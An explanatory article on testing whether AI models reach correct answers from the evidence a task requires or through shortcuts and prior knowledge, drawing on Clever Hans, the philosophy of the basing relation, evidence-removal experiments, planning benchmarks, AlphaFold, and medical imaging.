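# Right answers for the wrong reasons: testing whether an AI model used the evidence a task requires

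## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

An AI model is right for the wrong reasons when its answer is correct but did not come from the evidence the question required. Researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share a model gets right. That share doesn't show how the model reached its answers. For example, a model that names the correct disease when shown a chest X-ray may have recognized signs of it in the image, or it may have picked the most common disease on the list. An evaluator needs other tests to find out which happened.

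### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to read, count, do sums and tell the date, answering by tapping a forefoot. Investigators led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks by his owner, Mr von Osten, and found none. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that followed, in which he tested the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With numbers printed on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the totals.

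Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Smaller ones had misled earlier observers because Hans could peer round them. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. By watching von Osten, Pfungst found the cue. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and body slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners made these movements unintentionally, and onlookers who did not know about them never noticed them.

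Most of the vocabulary for testing AI models also applies to Hans. Each test he took was an *item*, meaning one question with its materials and its reference answer, or key. If the card showed an 8, the key was eight taps. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the final answer matches the key. The *required evidence* is the part of the materials, or the step of reasoning, that a competent solver would base the answer on. In Hans's tests, this was the numeral on the card. The *grounds* are what the answer actually depended on, regardless of how anyone explains it, and for Hans they were the movements of a man's head.

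Hans had learned a *shortcut*, a way to reach the correct answer without the required evidence. A shortcut works only while some accidental regularity holds. His worked because people who question a horse usually know the answer and stand where the horse can see them. *Prior knowledge* is what a solver learned in training, as opposed to what the item supplies. Hans had learned to watch his questioner. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, has learned many facts, including the answers to some test questions. Prior knowledge can be legitimate, and reading an X-ray requires it, but it becomes a shortcut when it replaces the evidence.

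### Two older distinctions

Philosophers have long asked when a person believes something *because of* the evidence, as opposed to merely having the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* calls the link between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it the "basing relation". The philosopher John Turri imagines two jurors who have closely followed the same evidence at a trial. Miss Knowit reaches her verdict from that evidence, while Miss Not reaches the same verdict from the defendant's appearance. On the most common account, a reason must cause the belief that is based on it. Alvin Plantinga's example shows that causing the belief is not enough. A man is so startled to see Sylvia that he spills his tea and scalds his leg, and he then believes that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia led to that belief, but it is not his reason for it. Bondy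 (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an alternative on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. An evaluator can try something similar on a model by removing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work on language and notes that someone who cannot read a text because their view is blocked has not lost the capacity to read. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that test scores can either overstate or understate competence. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few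 coloured grids change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, and they asked for both the rule and the grid. When OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, received the puzzles as text, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, though the team could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a correct grid but gave a rule about sorting the rarest colour codes and taking the second smallest. When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of them but a correct grid for only 29.2%, so its accuracy understated its grasp of the rules. Competence also differs from grounds, because competence is an ability across many tasks, whereas grounds concern a single answer. For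 example, a pupil who can do long division may still know 144 ÷ 12 by heart.

### Four kinds of result

If an evaluator grades both the answer and the evidence behind it, each item falls into one of four groups, because either can be right or wrong. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for all four groups from a test called OAKS-Novel, or OAKS-N. The test feeds each of 39 novels to a model in pieces of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and repeats the same multiple-choice questions after each piece. The model must follow things that change as the story moves on, such as Elizabeth Bennet's opinion of Mr Darcy. Human annotators marked the correct answer at every point and copied the sentence that justified each change. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether the reasoning given for an answer matched that evidence.

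| | Evidence right | Evidence wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 18.8% | 14.2% | 33.0% |
| **Answer wrong** | 19.7% | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| **Total** | 38.5% | 61.5% | 100% |

These are percentages of all judged cases, whether the answer was right or wrong, after Kim and colleagues removed those in which the model answered without explicit reasoning. The top row, which covers the correct answers, totals 33.0%, so about 43% of the correct answers (14.2 / 33.0) lacked correct evidence.

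Accuracy is that top-row total, so a model could score 33% whether all or none of its correct answers had sound evidence behind them. In these data, the evidence was right more often when the answer was correct (57% of cases) than when it was wrong (29%). But even when the evidence was right, the model chose the wrong option in just over half of cases, often because it confused several of the options.

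We can't assume the 43% holds for other models or tests. Kim and colleagues name neither the model behind the table nor the number of cases, and that model's accuracy of 33% is far below the 57.5% that the models in their study averaged on OAKS-N. Luck may also explain many of the right answers given with wrong evidence (the top right-hand cell). The questions have 5.5 options on average, so blind guessing would succeed about 18% of the time, and the model was right 23% of the time when its evidence was wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute these cases mostly to the model's knowledge of the books or its use of the wrong passage. Finally, the columns are based on another model's judgment of the evidence that the tested model *stated*, and the tested model may have based its answers on something else.

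### Why a single run cannot reveal the grounds

Many models produce a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give a short proof that grading this trace along with the answer cannot establish whether the model used the evidence the task requires. They study AI agents, which here means models that analyse data by writing and running code, and they count the record of those steps as part of the trace.

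For any run in which an agent examines data *E*, leaves a trace *τ* of its steps and their outputs, and gives an answer *a*, we can describe two agents that would both produce exactly *τ* and *a* on *E* but behave differently on other data. If someone edited the data to support a different answer, the first agent would switch to that answer and the second would still give *a*, so only the first agent's answer depends on the data.

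An evaluator who scores only the original run has the trace *τ*, the answer *a* and the key *c*\*. Any score is therefore a function *M*(*τ*, *a*, *c*\*). All three inputs are the same for the two agents, so they get the same score. This holds whether *M* is a simple comparison with the key, an expert's opinion of the whole trace, or the verdict of a judge model (a language model that grades another model's work).

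Adding more unaltered items does not show whether an agent used the required evidence, because an agent that used it and one that did not can give the same answers on all of them. If Pfungst had used only questioners who knew the answers, a horse that could count would have had the same record as one that watched the questioners' heads.

The proof shows what is possible, but not how many real models behave like the second agent. A trace can still make one explanation more likely than another, although the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect what produced its answer. The proof also applies only to runs in which the agent looked at the data. If the trace shows that the agent never opened the file, the answer did not come from the file, and no further test is needed. The result covers only scores computed from the trace, the answer and the key, so it does not rule out learning something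 from the model's internal workings.

One of Zhang and Li's own items asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, and the materials include a file of gene activity measured in individual cell nuclei. Given the full file, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a careful analyst would and answered PECAM1. Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the file and ran the agent again. It noted that the gene was "not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". That answer earned full marks under the benchmark's scoring rule.

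The agent's answer was reasonable, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other kinds of cell and the format forced a choice. A biologist in the same position might well have ticked the same box. But the mark does not prove that the agent found the answer in the data. Zhang and Li ran this item sixteen times across five models. All sixteen runs chose PECAM1 both with the full file and with that gene missing, although in the second case three also stated that the data were not enough to answer the question. When the researchers edited the file so that it pointed to another gene, five runs changed their answer and eleven did not. Scores on the original file could not have shown this difference, because all sixteen runs had given the same correct answer.

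### When the evidence and a shortcut are each enough

Opus 5.5 may still have used the data when it had the full file. The measurements and its prior knowledge of the four genes may each have been enough to lead it to PECAM1. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the four outer legs or the middle leg alone would hold it up. Similarly, a person may have two good reasons for a belief, each sufficient to produce it, and the belief then rests on both.

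When an answer is overdetermined, removing one of the reasons it rests on may not change it. Someone with two sufficient reasons for a belief can lose either one and still hold the belief. Similarly, if an evaluator removes only the evidence, a model with a second route to the answer gives the same result as a model that never used the evidence. The table shows what happens to a correct answer under each kind of removal, leaving aside lucky guesses.

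| What the answer depends on | Remove the evidence | Remove the shortcut | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Shortcut only | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Either one is enough | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Both are needed | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Hans belongs in the second row. Pfungst found that the horse tapped correctly even when nobody asked him the question, as long as the questioner had a number in mind and stood in view. He failed when he had the card in front of him but no cue to follow. A model in the third row needs more careful testing, because an evaluator who removed the evidence and the shortcut only separately could conclude that neither mattered, when in fact the model could answer using either one.

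A person may also have two routes to a belief but hold it because of only one. In Keith Lehrer's example, much discussed in the literature on basing, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He later finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he sees that it is sound. But the crime is so horrible that the argument alone could not convince him, and he keeps the belief only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. Marshall Swain agreed that the belief rests on the argument, because the argument would have sustained it if the cards had played no part. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer's belief depends on the cards alone, he does not know that his client is innocent.

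A model that carries out a sound analysis but then reports an answer it remembered is in much the same position as the lawyer. Removing the evidence or the shortcut will not always reveal this, because the model may switch to the one it had not been using and so appear to have used both. To see which one determines the model's answer, an evaluator has to change the evidence so that it supports one answer while the shortcut still leads to another.

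## When the model's reasons matter and when accuracy is enough

Editing the evidence in this way takes time, often an expert's. Whether an evaluator needs to do it depends on what they want to claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account of testing in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. On that account, the same benchmark result can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

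Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays gets 95% of a hospital's test cases right. People might then make any of these claims:

- This output is correct: the patient in this X-ray has pneumonia.
- The system will stay accurate under stated conditions: it will be right about 95% of the time on this hospital's patients, with the same scanners and the same mix of diseases.
- The system has the ability that the test names: it can recognize pneumonia in an X-ray.

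A doctor who can confirm the pneumonia by other means does not need to know how the model reached its diagnosis. Similarly, an evaluator who has tested enough cases from stated conditions can claim that the model is accurate under those conditions without knowing its reasons. The evaluator does need evidence about those reasons to claim that the model has an ability, because a model that relies on a shortcut can earn the same score without it, or to claim that the model will stay accurate in untested conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore advises authors to state the intended interpretation, the population and the decision at stake before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

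### Outputs that someone can check

In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as getting packages to the right cities. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks and ran every plan through VAL, a program that checks whether a plan works. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks, and the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. A dispatcher could use any of those 245 plans without knowing how the model found it, because VAL had already confirmed that the plan works.

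The same is true of a mathematical proof that passes Lean, a program that checks each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to make sure that the statement is the theorem they had in mind. Similarly, code that passes its tests may still fail on an input nobody tried.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a broader case for judging models by their results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he says the aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up science, and that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to object that they can do it only for some particular reason. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Mathematicians can judge that proof by reading it, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found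 it.

### Reliable predictions without an explanation

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, far too many to check by experiment. Nobody fully understands how AlphaFold makes these predictions, but scientists rely on it because they have compared samples of them with experimental results. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants predict structures before the experimental results are public. AlphaFold came close to experimental quality on most of the targets.

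AlphaFold also gives each position in a protein a confidence score out of 100. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured how far its predictions were from experimental structures at each level of confidence. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Positions off by more than 2 Å |
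|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

For comparison, two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by a median of 0.3 Å. With these figures, a biologist can decide how far to trust a prediction without knowing how AlphaFold made it. Terwilliger and colleagues still recommend experiments to confirm the details.

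A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts where a small molecule attaches to a protein. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the protein sequences to destroy the binding sites, for instance by filling them with bulky chemical groups. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in the same spot in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. It must have based those predictions on something other than the physical forces that hold the molecule there.

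AlphaFold 3's predictions can still be accurate. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested it on 489 molecules that bind to one viral protein, using structures that were not public when its training data ended. It placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for docking, a method that uses approximate physics. It was no less accurate for molecules unlike those in its training data than for similar ones.

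That accuracy did not carry over to a closely related task. When Kim, Correy and colleagues used AlphaFold 3's confidence scores to separate molecules that bind from molecules that do not, the scores did worse than docking on all three proteins they tried. The comparison gave docking an advantage, because docking had picked the candidate molecules. Even so, the 70% is evidence that AlphaFold 3 can place molecules already known to bind to this protein, not that it understands binding in general.

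The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. A less accurate model harms some patients' health, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for the harm.

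London sets strict conditions for relying on accuracy. He would restrict each system to the specific tasks it has been validated for, test it on several datasets and in prospective trials, and keep auditing it in use. One of his examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction holds only while hospitals keep doing that, and a hospital that used it to decide who needs intensive care would put these patients in danger.

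Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. An accurate system does little good if clinicians will not use it. But this is a reason to give clinicians explanations they will accept, and those explanations may not match what the model's answer depended on.

### What happens when conditions change

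London's safeguard is to test a system in the conditions where people will use it. To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose developers build and test an X-ray model at hospital A. A mark that one of the scanners leaves on the image predicts the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases there, but in only 60% at hospital B. Suppose also that a model reading the X-ray itself would be right 95% of the time at either hospital.

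Let *q* be the share of cases in which the model follows the mark and not the X-ray, and assume that those cases are otherwise typical. Its accuracy is then:

- Hospital A: 0.95*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*) = 0.95
- Hospital B: 0.60*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*) = 0.95 − 0.35*q*

| Cases in which the model follows the mark | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 95% | 77.5% |
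| All | 95% | 60% |

At hospital A, the model is 95% accurate whatever it relies on, and a test there can favour the worse model. A model that reads the X-ray and is right 90% of the time at both hospitals would score 5 points lower at hospital A than one that relies on the mark, but 30 points higher at hospital B. Real chest X-ray classifiers have failed at new hospitals in much the same way.

An evaluator who has cases with known diagnoses from hospital B can find the problem by measuring accuracy there. Fifty cases would probably be enough, since a model that reads the X-ray should get about 48 right and a model that follows the mark about 30. But a low score would not show the cause, because the X-rays at hospital B might be harder to read. It would also be little help in predicting the model's accuracy at hospital C. Testing what the model bases its diagnoses on at hospital A could give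 a warning before any other hospital relied on the model.

### Correct answers without support

In many uses, nobody can check a model's answer at the time it is given. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so they can trust these systems, including in fields where they cannot easily verify the results. She agrees that how much a model's reasons matter depends on the use, and she gives AlphaFold as a case where people may reasonably do without them.

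In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) ran an experiment in which a model sometimes answered without checking information it could have looked up. For each item, the open model Qwen3-32B received a table of five candidates and had to name the one that qualified under a rule. One entry that could change the answer was missing. The instructions defined missing entries as unknown, forbade assumptions and allowed one lookup, which would have supplied the entry. In one case, Lucas met all three requirements, while Emma met two and had no entry for the third. The model wrote that Emma might also qualify, then named Lucas as the only candidate who did, without looking up her entry.

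Across 64 such items, the model gave 21 answers that the visible table did not support. Eleven were right by luck and ten were wrong. A separate program found all 21 without using the answer key. It tried each possible value for the missing entry, and if the correct answer changed with the value, it counted any definite answer as unsupported. The program then fetched the entry and let the model answer again. The model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven lucky ones, which the table now supported.

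| | Before fetching the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Supported answers | 43 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

An extra turn alone would probably not have helped. When Bronder gave the model one with no new information, the model changed none of the 21 answers.

Lucky and wrong answers split almost evenly because the experiment gave each table two possible hidden values, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. In ordinary use, the split depends on how often the guess is true. If it were true 95% of the time, the model would have guessed just as often, but about 20 of the 21 unsupported answers would have been right, and accuracy before any lookup would have been about 63 of 64.

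The experiment does not show how common such guessing is. The tables were artificial, and when Bronder gave the same kinds of tasks to a version of Google's Gemma 4, the model used the lookup in all 512 trials and never gave an unsupported answer. The study also did not measure how often the checking program would require unnecessary lookups in everyday work.

### Whether a high score shows an ability

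In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubted that correct answers show that a model can reason. He proposed that language models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct likely text from patterns in their training data without working the problem out. His group had found that GPT-4 solved about 30% of block-stacking problems. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance fell sharply, although such changes don't hinder conventional planners. He also saw a risk of the Clever Hans effect when a person who knows the answer keeps asking a model to try again.

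Kambhampati does not object to using the answers. In the same paper, he recommended pairing language models with external programs that verify their plans. He now calls approximate retrieval a working hypothesis and thinks what models do falls between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

Newer models have overtaken some of the results behind this view. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their 360 planning tasks with a random string and ran the models again:

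| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |

In four of the eight types of task, Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which familiar puzzle lay behind the random names, so memory may have helped it. In the other four, it still solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with normal ones. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on PlanBench, a set of planning problems from Kambhampati's own group, including on problems with disguised names.

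Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. Bubeck attributes the collapse to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse on a variant of the puzzle, but the pattern fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning.

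These results weaken the case that models cannot plan, but accuracy alone is still not enough to show that they can. GPT-5 and LAMA had almost identical scores with normal names, and only the test with random names showed that GPT-5 relied partly on what the words meant. The same test provides the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro relies much less on word meanings.

A single score can also hide which ability a model has. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered 1,040 planning questions. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of answers better than one. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at working out what an action would do next, but hardly any better at working out which situations a series of actions could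 ever reach. The strongest models are much larger and may not share this weakness, but an overall planning score would not show whether they do.

### When to test the grounds

Accuracy is enough if an independent check covers every output that people will act on. It is also enough if the evaluator can test the model on cases from its actual conditions of use and will retest when those conditions change. If neither is possible, or if the claim is that the model has a particular ability, the evaluator needs evidence about what the model based its answers on.

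How much to spend on testing for a hidden shortcut depends on how much harm the shortcut would do. Suppose that hospital B expects to use the X-ray model on 10,000 patients, and that the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model always follows the scanner mark. If it does, its accuracy will be 60% instead of the 95% the hospital expects, which means 3,500 extra wrong readings. Multiplying that by the 10% chance gives an expected 350 extra wrong readings. The tests are worth running if they cost less than the harm from 350 wrong readings, assuming that they would detect the shortcut and that the hospital would then not use the model. If they would detect it only half the time, they are worth half as much. If the hospital would use the model whatever the results, it has no reason to pay for the tests.

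## Stating what evidence the task requires

Before an evaluator can remove or change the required evidence, they have to write down what it is for each item, because a benchmark usually supplies only a question, its materials and an answer key.

Exam designers already have methods for stating what evidence a task requires. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) describes one in which designers state what they want to claim about a student, what in the student's work would count as evidence, and what task would draw out that work. They also consider rebuttals, which are other explanations for the same work. For an X-ray question, the claim might be that a model can recognize pneumonia in the image, and one rebuttal is that it guessed pneumonia because the text mentioned a fever. An evaluator who lists the rebuttals in advance knows which shortcuts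 to test for.

### What to write down for each item

Since the 1980s, medical educators have built exams around key features, which are critical steps in solving a clinical problem or steps where students are likely to go wrong. Grumer, Brüstle and colleagues (2019), in *Validation and perception of a key feature problem examination in neurology*, chose 44 key features and then wrote 12 cases around them. Two neurologists who were not among the study's authors checked the cases for relevance and ambiguity, a third looked for other flaws, and 26 students tried the exam first. Even so, when three assessors classified the questions by the skill they required, they judged that 12 of the 44 needed only recall of facts, which shows that students may be able to answer a question from memory even if it was meant to test reasoning.

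The evaluator should describe the decisive finding or step precisely enough that another person could point to it. For example, the evaluator should write "the white patch in the lower right lung" rather than "the X-ray", which is too vague.

The evaluator also needs a list of acceptable routes to the answer. Many benchmarks come with one worked solution, but a competent solver may use another. For example, a pupil can find 25% of 48 by multiplying by 0.25 or by halving twice. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the acceptable routes as all the strategies that experts in the field would accept. If the list is too short, the evaluator will mistake good reasoning for a shortcut. Annotators can also mark a step as necessary that solvers can skip, as sometimes happens with questions written to require several documents.

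Finally, the evaluator records which answer the materials support, which may differ from the answer key. Where possible, the evaluator should determine this by calculation. For the question about endothelial cells, Zhang and Li took each of the four genes and subtracted its average activity in all other cells from its average activity in endothelial cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference, so it was the supported answer. The subtraction matters because a gene that is very active in every cell does not identify any one type.

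Zhang and Li fixed the calculation for each question in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator could choose whichever calculation gave the more convenient result after seeing the models' answers. If no calculation is available, a panel of experts can decide which answer the materials support, as long as the evaluator decides beforehand how to combine their opinions.

### Telling a shortcut from another valid method

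When a model reaches the right answer by an unexpected method, Ren and colleagues ask three questions:

- Does the method replace the step that the item is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
- Does it bypass the ability that the item is meant to test, or does it use that ability in a different way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

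A solution is a shortcut, or "solution hacking", if it replaces the step being tested, bypasses the ability that step is meant to test, and does not show that the answer is correct. The same technique can therefore be a shortcut in one solution and legitimate in another.

Suppose an item asks for every positive whole number *n* such that *n* + 1 divides *n*² + 7. One model tries the numbers from 1 to 10, finds that 1, 3 and 7 work, and stops. Its answer is correct, but it has not shown that no larger number works. A second model rewrites *n*² + 7 as (*n* + 1)(*n* − 1) + 8. Therefore *n* + 1 must divide 8, so *n* cannot be more than 7. The model then tries 1 to 7, which covers every possible case, and gives the same answer.

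Ren and colleagues give five contrasts of this kind:

| Technique | Shortcut | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidates | Guessing or recalling an answer and checking it against conditions that other answers might also meet | Trying candidates where this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
| Using a known result | Asserting a formula at the step where the solver should derive it | Citing an established theorem that the task allows, and applying it correctly |
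| Working through cases | Drawing a general conclusion from a few cases | Covering every relevant case, or proving the general claim |
| Calculating numerically | Searching for a number that the solver should derive | Checking a result already derived |
| Simplifying | Dropping a condition without saying so | Stating and justifying an approximation that the task permits |

Two of their chemistry examples show the difference. In one, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that this was 81% thallium, but didn't calculate the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. In the other, a model first used the data to derive an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the salt. It then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude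 the alternatives.

Some verdicts are less clear. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, found the primes near it and multiplied runs of six until one matched. This establishes the answer, because a whole number can be broken down into primes in only one way. Ren and colleagues call the method a shortcut, partly because, in their view, the check shows only that the candidate fits the given product. The problem's author may have wanted a more theoretical derivation.

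This solution is poor evidence that the model has the ability the author had in mind, but the model still had good grounds for its answer. An evaluator who finds a sound but unintended method can add it to the list of acceptable methods. If the claim is specifically about the intended method, the evaluator should rewrite the item so that the other method no longer works.

Experts may also disagree. In the study by Ren and colleagues, experts marked some solutions as borderline, but only one expert labelled each solution, so we don't know how often two would have agreed. For *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians rate medical benchmarks on several scales. The clinicians' agreement was 0.90 on whether someone could answer without the image, but 0.67 on how closely someone would need to study it, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.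 It therefore helps to ask experts narrow questions, and to have at least two answer independently before they see any model's solution. If they still disagree after discussing an item, the evaluator can leave it out or report the results under both readings.

### When prior knowledge is legitimate

Gu and colleagues give an example of a medical shortcut: a model diagnoses pneumonia from "productive cough + fever", which often accompany it in the training data, rather than from the X-ray. But doctors also use symptoms, and they consider how common each disease is. In *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that information about the patient makes radiologists' readings more accurate.

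The benefit can be small. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which five radiologists were right 77% of the time without this information and 80% with it. A 1990 study of 247 chest X-rays, which Castillo and colleagues include, found no significant difference. The information can also mislead readers. In a 1993 study of children's chest X-rays, readers reported more signs of disease on ambiguous but normal images when the history suggested a lung infection.

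Another study in the review suggests that a history helps readers decide where to look and what to look for. Nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.745 when they received the history before looking, 0.693 when they received it afterwards, and 0.675 when they had none. If the history had helped only by making some diagnoses more likely, it should have been about as useful afterwards.

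The question determines whether answering from the text alone is a shortcut. If the question is whether an X-ray shows a white patch, the patient's fever is not evidence either way. If the question is which diagnosis is most likely, the fever is part of the evidence, but the answer should usually depend on the X-ray too.

We can make this more exact with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by a factor that reflects the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose a white patch on the X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 10 and a normal X-ray multiplies them by 0.3. If the history alone gives a 60% chance of pneumonia, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A normal X-ray reduces them to 0.45, or a 31% chance.

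| Chance of pneumonia from the history | After a white patch | After a normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 31% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% |

To test whether a model uses a piece of evidence, an evaluator needs items where that evidence could change the answer. The first patient's diagnosis depends on what the X-ray shows, so a model that ignores the image will sometimes be wrong. The second patient most likely has pneumonia whatever the X-ray shows, so a model that answers "pneumonia" from the text alone gives the same answer as a careful doctor. Evaluators can't tell from that answer whether the model used the X-ray unless they ask for a probability.

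### Items that cannot test the use of evidence

Many existing test questions fail this requirement. Zhang and Li found that a single calculation on the supplied data could decide only 22 of 193 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on the conclusions of 41 published studies of individual cells. In four of those 22, the data did not support the answer key. One concerned a gene that was equally active in two types of lung cell, and another a gene that was missing from the files. In the other two, the data supported a different gene from the key, so an analyst who followed the data would have been marked wrong.

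That left 18 questions, or 9% of the original set. The other 171 are not necessarily bad questions, since some may be answerable with a longer analysis. But the 18 are probably simpler than the rest, so results on them may not apply to the whole benchmark. Two of the 18 still allowed a second defensible analysis. In one, several columns recorded how active the disease was, and an analyst could reasonably have used any of them.

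Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the science problems their experts examined were defective, with a wrong answer key or impossible conditions. They also advise against applying their three questions to items meant to test memory. A model that recalls the date of a treaty has done what such an item requires.

Sometimes the materials contain too little evidence for anyone to answer. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a model reads an interview and decides whether the person has a symptom of depression, such as poor sleep. The correct label comes from the person's score on a clinical scale or questionnaire, which may reflect things that never came up in the interview.

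Xu and colleagues wrote rules for which statements count as evidence. A statement counts only if it is about the person interviewed, concerns the period the scale covers, addresses the symptom in question, and isn't taken back later. In their example, a speaker mentions that their mother can't sleep and that they had insomnia themselves in college, and neither statement counts. The speaker then reports sleeping badly this week, which would count, but corrects this to last month, so the interview contains no usable evidence about the speaker's current sleep.

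Three small models, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, were given 87 questions about symptoms. Each got 52 right, and all three got the same 42 right. Only 8 of those 42 had sufficient evidence for the label. In 28, the evidence in the interview was missing or incomplete, so even a perfect reader could not have justified the label. In the other 6, the evidence supported the opposite answer. The 28 questions are themselves at fault, since a model that properly declined to answer them would have scored lower.

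Across 2,744 combinations of person and symptom, 82.8% lacked enough evidence. The share with enough evidence was 74.1% in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews but only 1.9% in a set of English interviews about distress. We can't say what caused the gap, because the two sets also used different scales and a language model had reformatted the English transcripts without anyone checking that they kept their clinical meaning.

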